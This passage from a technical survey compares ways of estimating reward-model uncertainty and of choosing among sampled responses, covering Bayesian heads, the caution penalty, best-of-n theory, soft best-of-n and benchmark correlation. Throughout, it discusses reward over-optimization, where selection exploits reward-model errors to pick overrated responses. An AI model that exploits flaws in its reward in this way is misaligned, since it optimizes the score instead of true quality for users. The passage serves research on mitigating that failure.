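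This problem is worse with a frozen backbone, where the ensemble members share every hidden state instead of just a common starting point. Penalized linear heads trained on the same pairs all come out identical, so an ensemble of them adds nothing to a single head. To get heads that differ, a developer would have to train each one on a different random sample of the pairs or use nonlinear heads.

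### A standard deviation from one linear head

With a frozen backbone and a linear head, there is a way to calculate the uncertainty without training a second model. A Bayesian linear head treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which the preference pairs narrow down. Write z for the hidden state that the head reads. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Before training, assume that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
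2. Find the most probable weights, ŵ, given the labels. They minimize the total Bradley–Terry loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², so this is an ordinary penalized head.
3. Compute the matrix H = λI + Σ σ(1 − σ) · d dᵀ, where the sum runs over the training pairs, d is the difference between the two hidden states in a pair, and σ is the predicted probability of the label. I is the identity matrix. H measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from ŵ.
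4. Approximate the distribution of the weights after training (the posterior) as a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. Statisticians call this a Laplace approximation.
5. Give a new response the score ŵ · z and the standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

If many training pairs differed along some direction, H is large in that direction and the weights there are well determined. If a response's hidden state points in a direction along which few pairs differed, its score has a large standard deviation.

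For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, H⁻¹ has about 17 million entries. A developer computes it once, and each standard deviation then takes about 17 million multiplications, a fraction of a percent of what an 8-billion-parameter backbone needs to process one token.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one for how directly a response answers and one for how many scientific references it cites. Many training pairs differed in directness and few differed in references, so H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trained weights are 1 for directness and 0.8 for references.

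| Response | z | Score | Standard deviation | Score − 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes in boiling water" | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | √(1.5²/100) = 0.15 | 1.35 |
| A rambling answer with many references | (0.5, 2) | 2.1 | √(0.5²/100 + 2²/4) ≈ 1.00 | 1.10 |

The rambling answer has the higher score but loses after the penalty. It would still win if k were below about 0.7.

Preference pairs contain no information about the weights on the parts of the hidden state that reflect only the prompt. If these weights add 9 to the variance of both egg answers, the standard deviations become 3.00 and 3.16, the gap between them shrinks from 0.85 to 0.16, and the rambling answer is selected again. Subtracting a multiple of the variance avoids this because the 9 is the same for both answers and cancels.

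### Do the estimates track real errors?

The uncertainty is useful only if it's larger for overrated responses. Zhang, Ton and colleagues checked this for a similar formula in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Their matrix adds up individual responses' hidden states instead of differences within pairs, so the uncertainty reflects how familiar the prompt and response are together. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network, this uncertainty bounds the error in the score up to a constant.

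They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, then ran reinforcement learning against the proxy and recorded the uncertainty during training. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same size in total, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and adding two more models didn't solve the problem.

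Using the uncertainty as a penalty during reinforcement learning gave mixed results. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, with people settling the unclear cases, the penalized policy beat the ordinary one 50 to 30 on 100 summaries. On 200 dialogue prompts it won 33.5 percent and lost 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did better with a method that penalizes the policy's average output instead of each response separately, but they didn't test best-of-n. They also fully trained the backbone before freezing it, so the results don't show how the estimate works on a language model that hasn't been trained on preferences.

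Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) did test best-of-n, in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, extends the Bayesian calculation from the head to the LoRA matrices inside the backbone. They train a reward model with LoRA as usual, fit a normal distribution around the trained weights, and calculate how sensitive a response's score is to small changes in those weights. The score's variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the list of sensitivities and Σ is the covariance of the weights. For a linear head alone, g is z, so the formula is the same as before. With the LoRA weights included, the estimate also covers some of the uncertainty about the features.

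The experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score fell at large n. Subtracting the uncertainty improved it considerably, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the variance. An ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and applying Laplace-LoRA to every member worked best.

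When combining the ensemble members, Yang and colleagues assume the members' errors are independent, so averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's. Eisenstein's results suggest that this assumption is too optimistic for models with a common backbone. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to three-fifths. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ensembles of LoRA models helped best-of-n about as much as ensembles of fully trained models, while ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little.

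The broadest comparison of these methods is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It covers a Bayesian linear head, 20 nonlinear heads on one frozen backbone, eight LoRA models, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the last hidden state of a fine-tuned model. Each method gives every response an interval around its score, and a comparison counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. With a for overall accuracy, C for the share of all pairs that are confident and right, and W for the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

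C / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a).

A reward model that ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly, and is confidently right on 50 percent and confidently wrong on 5 percent, gets 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46.

No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most of them, but it scored below the 20 nonlinear heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The choice of backbone mattered more. On ordinary Qwen3 language models, the two frozen methods did worse than the two that fine-tuned the model. They improved greatly on backbones already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. This is consistent with the results for ProbeRM.

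*RewardUQ* leaves out best-of-n and reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates on their own. It tests them on RewardBench, whose response pairs were not selected for extreme scores. A method can therefore rank first there and still miss the unusual responses that best-of-n selects when n is large.

### Errors in the frozen features

A Bayesian linear head measures uncertainty about its weights and takes the hidden states as given. If the backbone produces nearly the same hidden state for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, the head gives both nearly the same score and standard deviation, whatever the value of k.

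More data can lower a Bayesian head's uncertainty without making its scores more accurate. The standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as many pairs make it about a tenth as large, whether or not the hidden states contain the information needed. The head on Yang, Ding and colleagues' frozen backbone had stopped improving on Unified-Feedback by 40,000 pairs. A Bayesian version would have reported about a third as much uncertainty at 400,000 pairs as at 40,000, with the same accuracy. If labelers consistently favor long answers, more pairs also lower the reported uncertainty while the head continues to reward length.

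Eisenstein and colleagues similarly criticize calculated uncertainty in general, because it accounts for the limited number of preference pairs but not for doubt about the features that pretraining produced. Zhang and colleagues defend the last-layer approach by arguing, as Huang, Xia and colleagues did, that the head is more likely to fail than the backbone. This is plausible for a large backbone, especially one already trained as a reward model, but less plausible for a small frozen language model whose head stops improving early.

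### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A method called caution doesn't try to estimate the error in a score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalize responses that look unusual to the reward model. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where some agents earn a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

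1. Take a finished reward model, freeze it, and choose one of its layers.
2. Have the policy write ordinary responses to a set of training prompts. No labels are needed.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the hidden states that the chosen layer computes for these responses.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predictor's output and the real hidden state.
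5. Subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward score, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on text like its training data and inaccurate on anything else, so a large distance indicates an out-of-distribution response.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and raised n from 1 to 512. Each cell of the table lists the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

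| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell almost 8 points from its peak to n = 512 with the reward model alone, and 1.5 points with the caution penalty. The paper's description of accuracy with caution as rising steadily with n is therefore slightly too generous. Its headline improvement of 15.5 percent is a relative figure that compares peak accuracy with caution to the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. The gain from caution is 9.6 points when both are measured at n = 512, and 3.3 points when their peaks are compared.

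The most surprising result is in the last column, where choosing the most typical response, without a reward model score, beat the reward model on all three tests and the combination on two. On GSM8K, adding the reward score to the penalty gained only about a point. So these experiments are partly evidence that this reward model scored responses to these tasks poorly, and they don't show how much caution would add to a good one.

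Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that ignored this instruction, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution in the right form rose from 976th to first. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few options, so an accuracy of 1.7 percent is much worse than guessing. The reward model may often have been picking responses without a readable final answer.

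Selection accuracy depends on the predictor's design. When Yu and colleagues trained it to imitate a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. A larger predictor reproduced the hidden states about twice as accurately but made selection worse, apparently because it also reproduced them well for unusual responses. Accuracy was less sensitive to the penalty's weight. After they scaled the score and the penalty to the same spread, giving the penalty 60 to 80 percent of the weight kept accuracy at n = 512 above 80 percent.

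Caution assumes that the reward model is reliable on the policy's typical responses and unreliable elsewhere. The paper proves that caution beats best-of-n under a version of this assumption, in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of the features. Yu and colleagues use the policy's own samples as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, which is usually unavailable. The samples may not match that data, and typical responses aren't necessarily good ones. On GSM8K the policy's usual answer is right most of the time, so favoring familiar responses helps. If a policy answers the egg question vaguely half the time, the predictor will learn to predict vague answers well and the penalty will favor them. A strong penalty could also reject an excellent response because it is unusual, and finding rare, excellent responses is one of the main reasons to draw hundreds of samples.

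## 2024–2026: whether best-of-n is the right way to select

Ensembles and the caution method change the scores but still keep the highest-scoring response. Since 2024, several theoretical papers have examined whether that is a good rule. Their conclusions differ mainly because they measure success differently. Best-of-n is close to the best possible rule when success is measured by the reward model's own score, but it can fall well short when the measure is average true quality. It is also close to the best possible when the measure is how often the selected response beats an ordinary one, provided the developer chooses n well.

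### Nearly the highest score for a given KL divergence

Among policies with a given KL divergence from the starting policy π, the one with the highest average score is π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, which is the target of Liu and colleagues' statistical rejection sampling. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of π's responses that score lower. The two are easy to compare if the scores follow a normal distribution, because the optimal policy at a KL divergence of K then raises the average score by √(2K) standard deviations.

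| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 3.04 | 3.24 |

Best-of-n gets 91 to 94 percent of the possible gain, and it needs only samples and scores.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the gap closes in a simplified setting. The policy draws each of a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution p, and the response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of samples grows exponentially with length, n = e^(mδ). The proof has three main steps:

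1. The score depends only on how often each token appears. The chance that a response has token frequencies v is roughly e^(−m·KL(v‖p)).
2. With e^(mδ) draws, the batch almost certainly contains every mix of tokens whose divergence from p is below δ, and hardly any beyond it. The winner has the highest-scoring mix within that limit, which is also the mix that the optimal policy produces.
3. If a policy stays within the same KL budget as the optimal one and its average score is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. Nearly equal scores therefore mean nearly equal policies.

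The result is far from ordinary use, since n would be about 5 × 10²¹ with δ = 0.1 and 500 tokens. The divergence that goes to zero is also measured per token, and a gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to half a nat over 500 tokens. A small numerical test in the same paper is more relevant to practice. With random policies and scores over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

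Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof to policies in which each token depends on the few before it. They also showed that the two policies are identical for a single draw only if the score is a constant plus β(n − 1)·ln u, which means that scores have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it. Kwa and colleagues found that real scores usually look closer to normal, so best-of-n comes near the optimum without reaching it.

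Best-of-n is even closer to optimal if the goal is to outscore a single response from the starting policy as often as possible. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n is essentially the policy that RLHF would learn from a transformed version of the score, and that this transformation gives the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the highest possible win rate is 80.4 percent, and best-of-4 achieves 80.0 percent. At n = 16, the figures are 94.13 and 94.12 percent.

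All of these results treat the reward model's score as the goal, so they hold even when the score is a poor measure of quality. If a reward model has learned to give apologies high scores, for example, best-of-n is still nearly optimal at raising the score, but it does so by selecting apologies.

### Coverage and the cost of an imperfect score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, dropped the assumption that the score is right. They compare a selection rule with a target policy π* that gives better answers, and call the difference in average true quality the regret. Two quantities limit how small the regret can be. One is the reward model's typical error ε, the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality on the policy's ordinary responses. The other is coverage, or how likely the policy is to produce the target's answers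 at all:

C = average of π*(y) / π(y), over responses y from the target.

If the target always gives the six-minute egg answer and the policy gives it 20 percent of the time, C is 5. If the policy gives it only once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000, so a high C means poor coverage.

Coverage matters because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the few responses that the target prefers. An error of ε on ordinary responses can become an error of up to √C · ε on the target's. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can avoid this entirely. For every rule, there is some case where

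regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

For best-of-n they prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · ln(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

where R is the top of the quality scale. The first term is the cost of drawing too few responses to find a good one, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of picking overrated responses. It grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so the average error on its picks can be up to √n times the ordinary error.

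If R = 1, C = 5 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound falls from 0.53 at n = 10 to 0.15 at n = 100, then rises to 0.32 at n = 1,000. The limit for any selection rule is on the order of √C · ε, or about 0.02. Even the best choice of n doesn't close the gap between the bound and this limit. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a thousandth would cut the regret only to a hundredth.

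These are worst cases, in which the errors are on exactly the rare responses that a large n brings in. The theorem shows that quality can fall even when the average error is small, but not that this is likely.

However, with the right n, best-of-n does about as well as any rule if the target never raises a response's probability to much more than C times its original value. Problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition because the natural target is the policy restricted to correct answers, which makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. Cases where quality comes in many degrees are harder.

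### A pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues' alternative separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims for the policy

π_β(y) = π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets how cautious the rule is and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The steps are:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average 1 over the batch.
3. Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

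Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the rule returns the top response three times out of four and the second-highest the rest of the time. With β = 0.2, the chances are about 0, 8, 33 and 58 percent, in the same order. With β = 0.05, the rule always returns the top response.

The pessimistic rule's weights grow linearly with the score, whereas the KL-optimal policy's grow exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule can make a response at most about 10 times as likely, however many samples it draws, while the KL-optimal policy can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. The linear weights exactly maximize the average score minus β times a chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so the penalty directly limits C, the quantity that lets errors grow.

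With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the limit that applies to every selection rule. For any fixed β, drawing more samples can't push the regret above a set level, although quality may still fall a little if it started above the guaranteed level. But nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt, so the developer has to tune β by experiment, much as they would tune n.

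The pessimistic rule did modestly better than best-of-n in the experiments. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell lists the result for the pessimistic rule first, then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
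| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored it, because the team used the best β for each case but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-8,192 was worse than no selection. All three tests have right and wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues' own theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well in that situation. They left tests on graded quality for later work.

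### Counting wins instead of quality

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by using a different measure of success. (Block is also an author of the Huang paper.) They measure win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh response from the policy, with ties counting as half.

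Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of ordinary responses that it puts in the wrong order, written ε_pair here. Their main argument for this measure is that reward models learn from comparisons, which don't show how much better one response is than the other. Doubling every score also changes the squared error, even though best-of-n still picks the same response.

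They also replace C with a different measure of coverage, E_M. It is the part of the target's probability that cannot be reached when each response can be at most M times as likely as it is under the policy. In the egg example, where the policy gives the six-minute answer 20 percent of the time, E₄ is 0.2 and E₅ is 0.

Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

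n · ε_pair · ln(1/ε_pair) + E_M, with M = n / ln(1/ε_pair).

For every selection rule, there is a case where the shortfall is at least a constant times the minimum over M of M · ε_pair + E_M. This lower bound matches the upper bound for best-of-n apart from the logarithm, so no rule can guarantee a much better result than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The first term of the best-of-n bound still grows with n, so best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking.

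The two papers don't contradict each other, because rare responses can change average quality a lot while barely changing the win rate. Suppose 98 percent of a policy's answers have a quality between 0.45 and 0.55, 1 percent are brilliant (1.0) and 1 percent are disastrous (0). A rule that always returns an answer at 0.55 wins 99 percent of the time. A rule that returns a brilliant answer 60 percent of the time and a disastrous one otherwise wins only 60 percent of the time, but its average quality is higher, at 0.6 rather than 0.55. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses of this kind.

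Win rate seems the better measure for a chatbot's everyday answers, where small improvements are worth having and the size of the scores means little. It is a poor measure where a few answers could do serious harm, because a rule that returns a bad answer once in 100 tries loses about one point of win rate whether that answer is a clumsy joke or advice to take a fatal dose of a drug.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. If a reward model puts 10 percent of pairs in the wrong order, the first term, ignoring the constant, passes 1 at n = 5, and a shortfall in win rate can never be larger than 1. The theorem is therefore no evidence that best-of-16 is safe with such a model, though it does show that a cleverer selection rule would have the same problem in the worst case. When the opponent is another model instead of the policy itself, the bound also grows with L, which measures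 how much more likely a response can be under the opponent than under the policy. For long responses from two different language models, L could be enormous.

For developers who want to raise n safely, Sriraman and Block propose a very simple variant: draw n responses, then return one at random from the top n/M. With M = 16, that means one of the top 4 out of 64, or one of the top 100 out of 1,600. As n grows, this becomes threshold rejection with a separate threshold for each prompt. The shortfall is at most a constant times

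E_M + M · ε_pair + 1/n,

which no longer rises with n.

In the earlier example, one response in 100 gets a 10-point glitch, and best-of-200 usually returns a glitched one. The top-sixteenth rule returns a glitched response only 16 percent of the time, however large n is, and its average quality is about 1.7, a little better than best-of-16. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n is fixed anyway. They also prove that Huang's pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. Their paper is theoretical, so the variant's performance with real reward models is still unknown.

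### Soft best-of-n

A different way to select less strictly is to choose among the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, pick candidate i with probability

e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(r₁/T) + … + e^(rₙ/T)).

T is a temperature, separate from the one the policy uses to sample tokens. Here is how it works for three answers to the egg question:

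| Answer | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 1.2 | 60.6% | 98.2% |
| Decent | 0.8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Vague | 0.4 | 12.2% | 0.03% |

T works like β in statistical rejection sampling: values near zero give ordinary best-of-n, and very high values give no selection. At T = 0.5, selection would often skip a top answer that the reward model scored too high, but it would skip a top answer that merited its score just as often.

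With T fixed and n growing, the selected responses approach the optimal policy with β = T. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that policy to soft best-of-n is at most

(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2T)),

where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. At T = 0.5 and n = 16 this is 0.09 nats, so the match is already close. At T = 0.1, getting the bound down to 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples. The 1/n rate can't be improved in general.

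In a numerical example with three possible outcomes, ordinary best-of-n stayed clearly below the best trade-off between score and KL divergence until n reached about 50, while soft best-of-n could follow that trade-off closely. With so few outcomes, n is a coarse control, and T allows finer adjustments.

These bounds again take the score as the goal. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, studied soft best-of-n with an imperfect score, after converting scores to percentiles between 0 and 1. They show that its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

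ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−1/T)) ).

This never exceeds 1/T, however large n becomes, so at T = 0.5 selection can't move the policy by more than 2 nats. Their theory and experiments both indicate that smoothing reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

This protection depends heavily on converting scores to percentiles. In the glitch example, soft best-of-n on the raw scores with T = 2 would still return a glitched response about 60 percent of the time at large n, because the 10 extra points multiply its weight by e⁵, or about 148. On percentiles, glitched responses can only occupy the top 1 percent, and soft best-of-n returns one less than 10 percent of the time even at T = 0.1.

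For scores between 0 and 1, the main difference between the rules is how much more likely they can make any one response:

| Rule | Largest possible increase in a response's probability |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n times |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | about M times |
| Pessimistic rule | about 1/β times |
| Soft best-of-n | e^(1/T) times |

Only the limit for best-of-n rises with the number of samples. The other rules need a second setting to prevent this rise, and its right value depends on the reward model's errors. The developer can estimate those errors only by checking selected responses against a better measure than the score. Sriraman and Block note that soft best-of-n, even in later work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), has no guarantees substantially better than those for best-of-n.

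*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) offers a rough conversion between n and temperature. Under strong assumptions, the paper's formula makes best-of-n equivalent to sampling from the optimal policy at

T ≈ σ / (a − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2a)), with a = √(2 ln n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives 0.62σ for n = 16, 0.45σ for n = 64 and 0.34σ for n = 512. Using 32 times as many samples only about halves the temperature, which may be why developers often get away with a poorly tuned n.

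Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also point out that hard and soft selection both choose among whole responses, so they discard the good parts of rejected ones. Suppose a response has 10 independent parts of equal importance and its score is their sum. Best-of-16 on whole responses raises the score by about 5.6 standard deviations of a single part. Picking the best of 16 versions of each part requires generating the same amount of text and raises the score by about 17.7. Matching that with whole responses would take tens of millions of samples. The paper acknowledges that real text doesn't split this neatly. A reward model trained on finished responses may also score fragments inaccurately.

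### Selecting by pairwise preferences

All of these rules need one score per response, so none of them can represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the scores with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws n responses and compares every pair. It then computes a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the responses. If a response is chosen with these probabilities, no response in the batch is preferred to it more than half the time on average.

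Suppose people prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent and C to A 60 percent. A has the highest average win rate, so a rule based on averages would always return A, which loses to C 60 percent of the time. The equilibrium returns C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. Against this mixture, A, B and C each win half the time.

If one response in the batch beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium always returns it. When preferences follow a single ranking, Best-of-Nash therefore picks the same response as best-of-n, but for a batch of 64 it has to compare 2,016 pairs, while a reward model scores only 64 responses. The team also developed Nash Mirror Descent, a faster way to find the equilibrium that still requires comparing the pairs. It starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly raises those of responses that do well against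 the current mixture.

The paper's main guarantee concerns how far any challenger can beat the selected response. If the strongest challenger wins with probability w, then 2w − 1 is at most

3 · ε · C_max, provided that n ≥ 4 · ln(2/ε) · C_max.

Here ε is the preference model's typical error and C_max is the largest coverage value over all possible targets. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant, no method can do better in the worst case. But C_max is one divided by the probability of the policy's least likely response. If any response has a probability of one in a trillion, the guarantee requires trillions of samples, and it will never apply to responses of ordinary length.

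The case for the method therefore depends on experiments. On three preference datasets, both versions substantially improved on the starting policy, and on summaries of Reddit posts they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned policy. Ordinary best-of-n usually improves on the starting policy too, so the first result is weak evidence for the method. The extra comparisons are worthwhile only if circular preferences are common among responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model gained little on larger backbones, which gives little reason to expect that they are.

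## 2025–2026: whether accuracy on benchmarks predicts good selection

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts whose better and worse responses are already known. Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the better response higher. Best-of-n depends on something slightly different, which is whether the reward model ranks a good response first among many from one policy. Across a wide range of text reward models, the more accurate ones also tend to select better. Among reward models of similar accuracy, the benchmark predicts selection much less well.

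### One right answer among four

The original RewardBench consists of pairs of responses, so random guessing scores 50 percent. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

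The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, math, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u." A sixth group has questions with several right answers, like naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly favoring one color. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The responses come from 20 language models, partly because the team found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built from.

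Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict good selection by running best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That figure depends on the policy. The team chose a fairly weak one, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained on examples but not yet on preferences. With stronger policies, too many of the 16 responses were right for the choice to matter much. The figure also depends on how much the reward models differ. The paper lists individual results for 17 of them, and these have a correlation of 0.92. The correlation falls to 0.66 without three very poor models, which the team spoiled on purpose by reversing labels.

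The next table shows six of the 17 reward models. The last column gives the average score of a policy trained against each one with PPO, starting from a policy that scored 54.1. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Backbone and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
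| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, trained too hard | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The very poor reward model is easy to identify from its benchmark score. But the reward model trained on Skywork data scored 6.7 points higher on the benchmark than the one trained on Tulu data, and the outputs it selected scored 3.6 points lower.

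The link between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results was weaker still. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that averaged about 60. The three that started from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were best at selection, yet they hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that for PPO the reward model should come from the same family as the policy, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading it. The same pattern appeared on four other benchmarks.

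*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker correlations for benchmarks that test individual users' preferences. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.09 for each of two earlier benchmarks and 0.26 for its own. With PPO, it was 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. After rounding, these values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison ranked only six reward models. With so few models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

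### Held-out comparisons from the training data

A developer can also test a reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, did this with three scorers, all trained on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries and from the same starting model:

- an ordinary reward model with a linear head;
- a scorer without a head, which adds up the log-probabilities that the language model gives to the response's tokens;
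- the same sum measured relative to a reference model, which is the score implied by direct preference optimization.

The ordinary reward model predicted the held-out preferences most accurately, and the third scorer was the least accurate. Each scorer then picked the best of N summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results. As N grew, the scorers' win rates settled into the same order as their accuracy.

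Swamy and colleagues call this correlation perfect, but they compared only three scorers, which would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The same order did hold for summaries from two different policies. The experiment gives good reason to prefer a scalar head to summed log-probabilities, but because the scorers differed in design, it is weaker evidence for choosing between two scalar heads.

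A reward model much smaller than the policy selected outputs nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear gain. Stiennon and colleagues had found that accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries rises steadily with reward model size, so some of the accuracy gained from size may do little to improve best-of-n selection.

### Training a head on altered captions

With a frozen backbone, researchers can change the training pairs and know that only the head responds. Li, Fan and colleagues took advantage of this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026. They froze Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images as well as text, and trained linear heads without any human preference labels:

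1. Take an image and a caption that a person wrote for it.
2. Make a worse copy of the caption. Usually this means changing a color, number, size or position word, so that a red fence becomes a blue one. Some copies have shuffled sentences or an ending from another caption, and a few are captions of a different image.
3. Run both versions through the frozen backbone with the image, and average the hidden states over the caption's tokens at one intermediate layer.
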